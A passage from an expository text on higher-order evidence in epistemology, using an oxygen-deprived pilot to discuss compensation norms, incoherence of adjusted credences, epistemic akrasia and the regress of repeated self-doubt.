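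Joshua DiPaolo's *Second best epistemology* (2019) distinguishes norms of perfection, which describe how to be perfect, from norms of compensation, which describe how people should make up for their imperfections. It counts the advice to take one's fallibility into account as a norm of compensation. The pilot's adjustment could then be right even though a perfect reasoner's credence would be 0.95. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz welcomes this way of reconciling the two demands, but points out that it does not show people should compensate. Someone could insist that the pilot should simply accept the risk of being badly wrong. The comparison of policies gives a reason to compensate, at least for people who know roughly how often they make mistakes.

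Compensation can also make a person incoherent. Suppose the pilot works out that 340 litres of fuel will last more than eight hours at 40 litres an hour. A coherent reasoner would be certain of this, because it is arithmetic. But if the pilot applies the same adjustment, her credence should be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, Dogramaci (2018) proposes that credences, including those in logical truths, are rational if they come from reasoning that follows plausible rules. His framework could allow the pilot's credence of 0.9 because it does not require immediate certainty of every logical truth.

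The pilot might try to keep her conclusion while accepting that she should not hold it, which would be epistemic akrasia. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, also apply the term to a person who lacks a belief she thinks she ought to have. They observe that akrasia could be rational only if false beliefs can be. If it is rational for the pilot to believe that she has enough fuel, then her belief that this is irrational must be false. Her akrasia could still be rational if misleading evidence can justify false beliefs about rationality. Even then, she would have trouble deciding where to land, because she would be relying on a conclusion she considered unreliable.

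Adjusting also has a problem, because the pilot must calculate 0.86 with the same brain. If she doubts that result in the same way, she gets 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.788, and doubting again gives about 0.73. Each further repetition brings her closer to 0.5, whatever her instruments show. Lasonen-Aarnio raises a similar worry about any rule for responding to higher-order evidence, because a person can always get evidence that she has misapplied it.

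The repetition is justified only if each adjustment brings a new risk of error as large as the first. Multiplying two numbers is easier than planning a flight, so the added risk should be much smaller. The pilot can also avoid most of it by following a rule that someone with enough oxygen worked out on the ground, such as "after an oxygen warning, land at the nearest suitable airport". The difficult reasoning is then done before she needs it, as it is when a designer looks for a bounded-optimal program in advance. She could still misread the warning or forget the rule, but a short instruction leaves less room for error than a new calculation.
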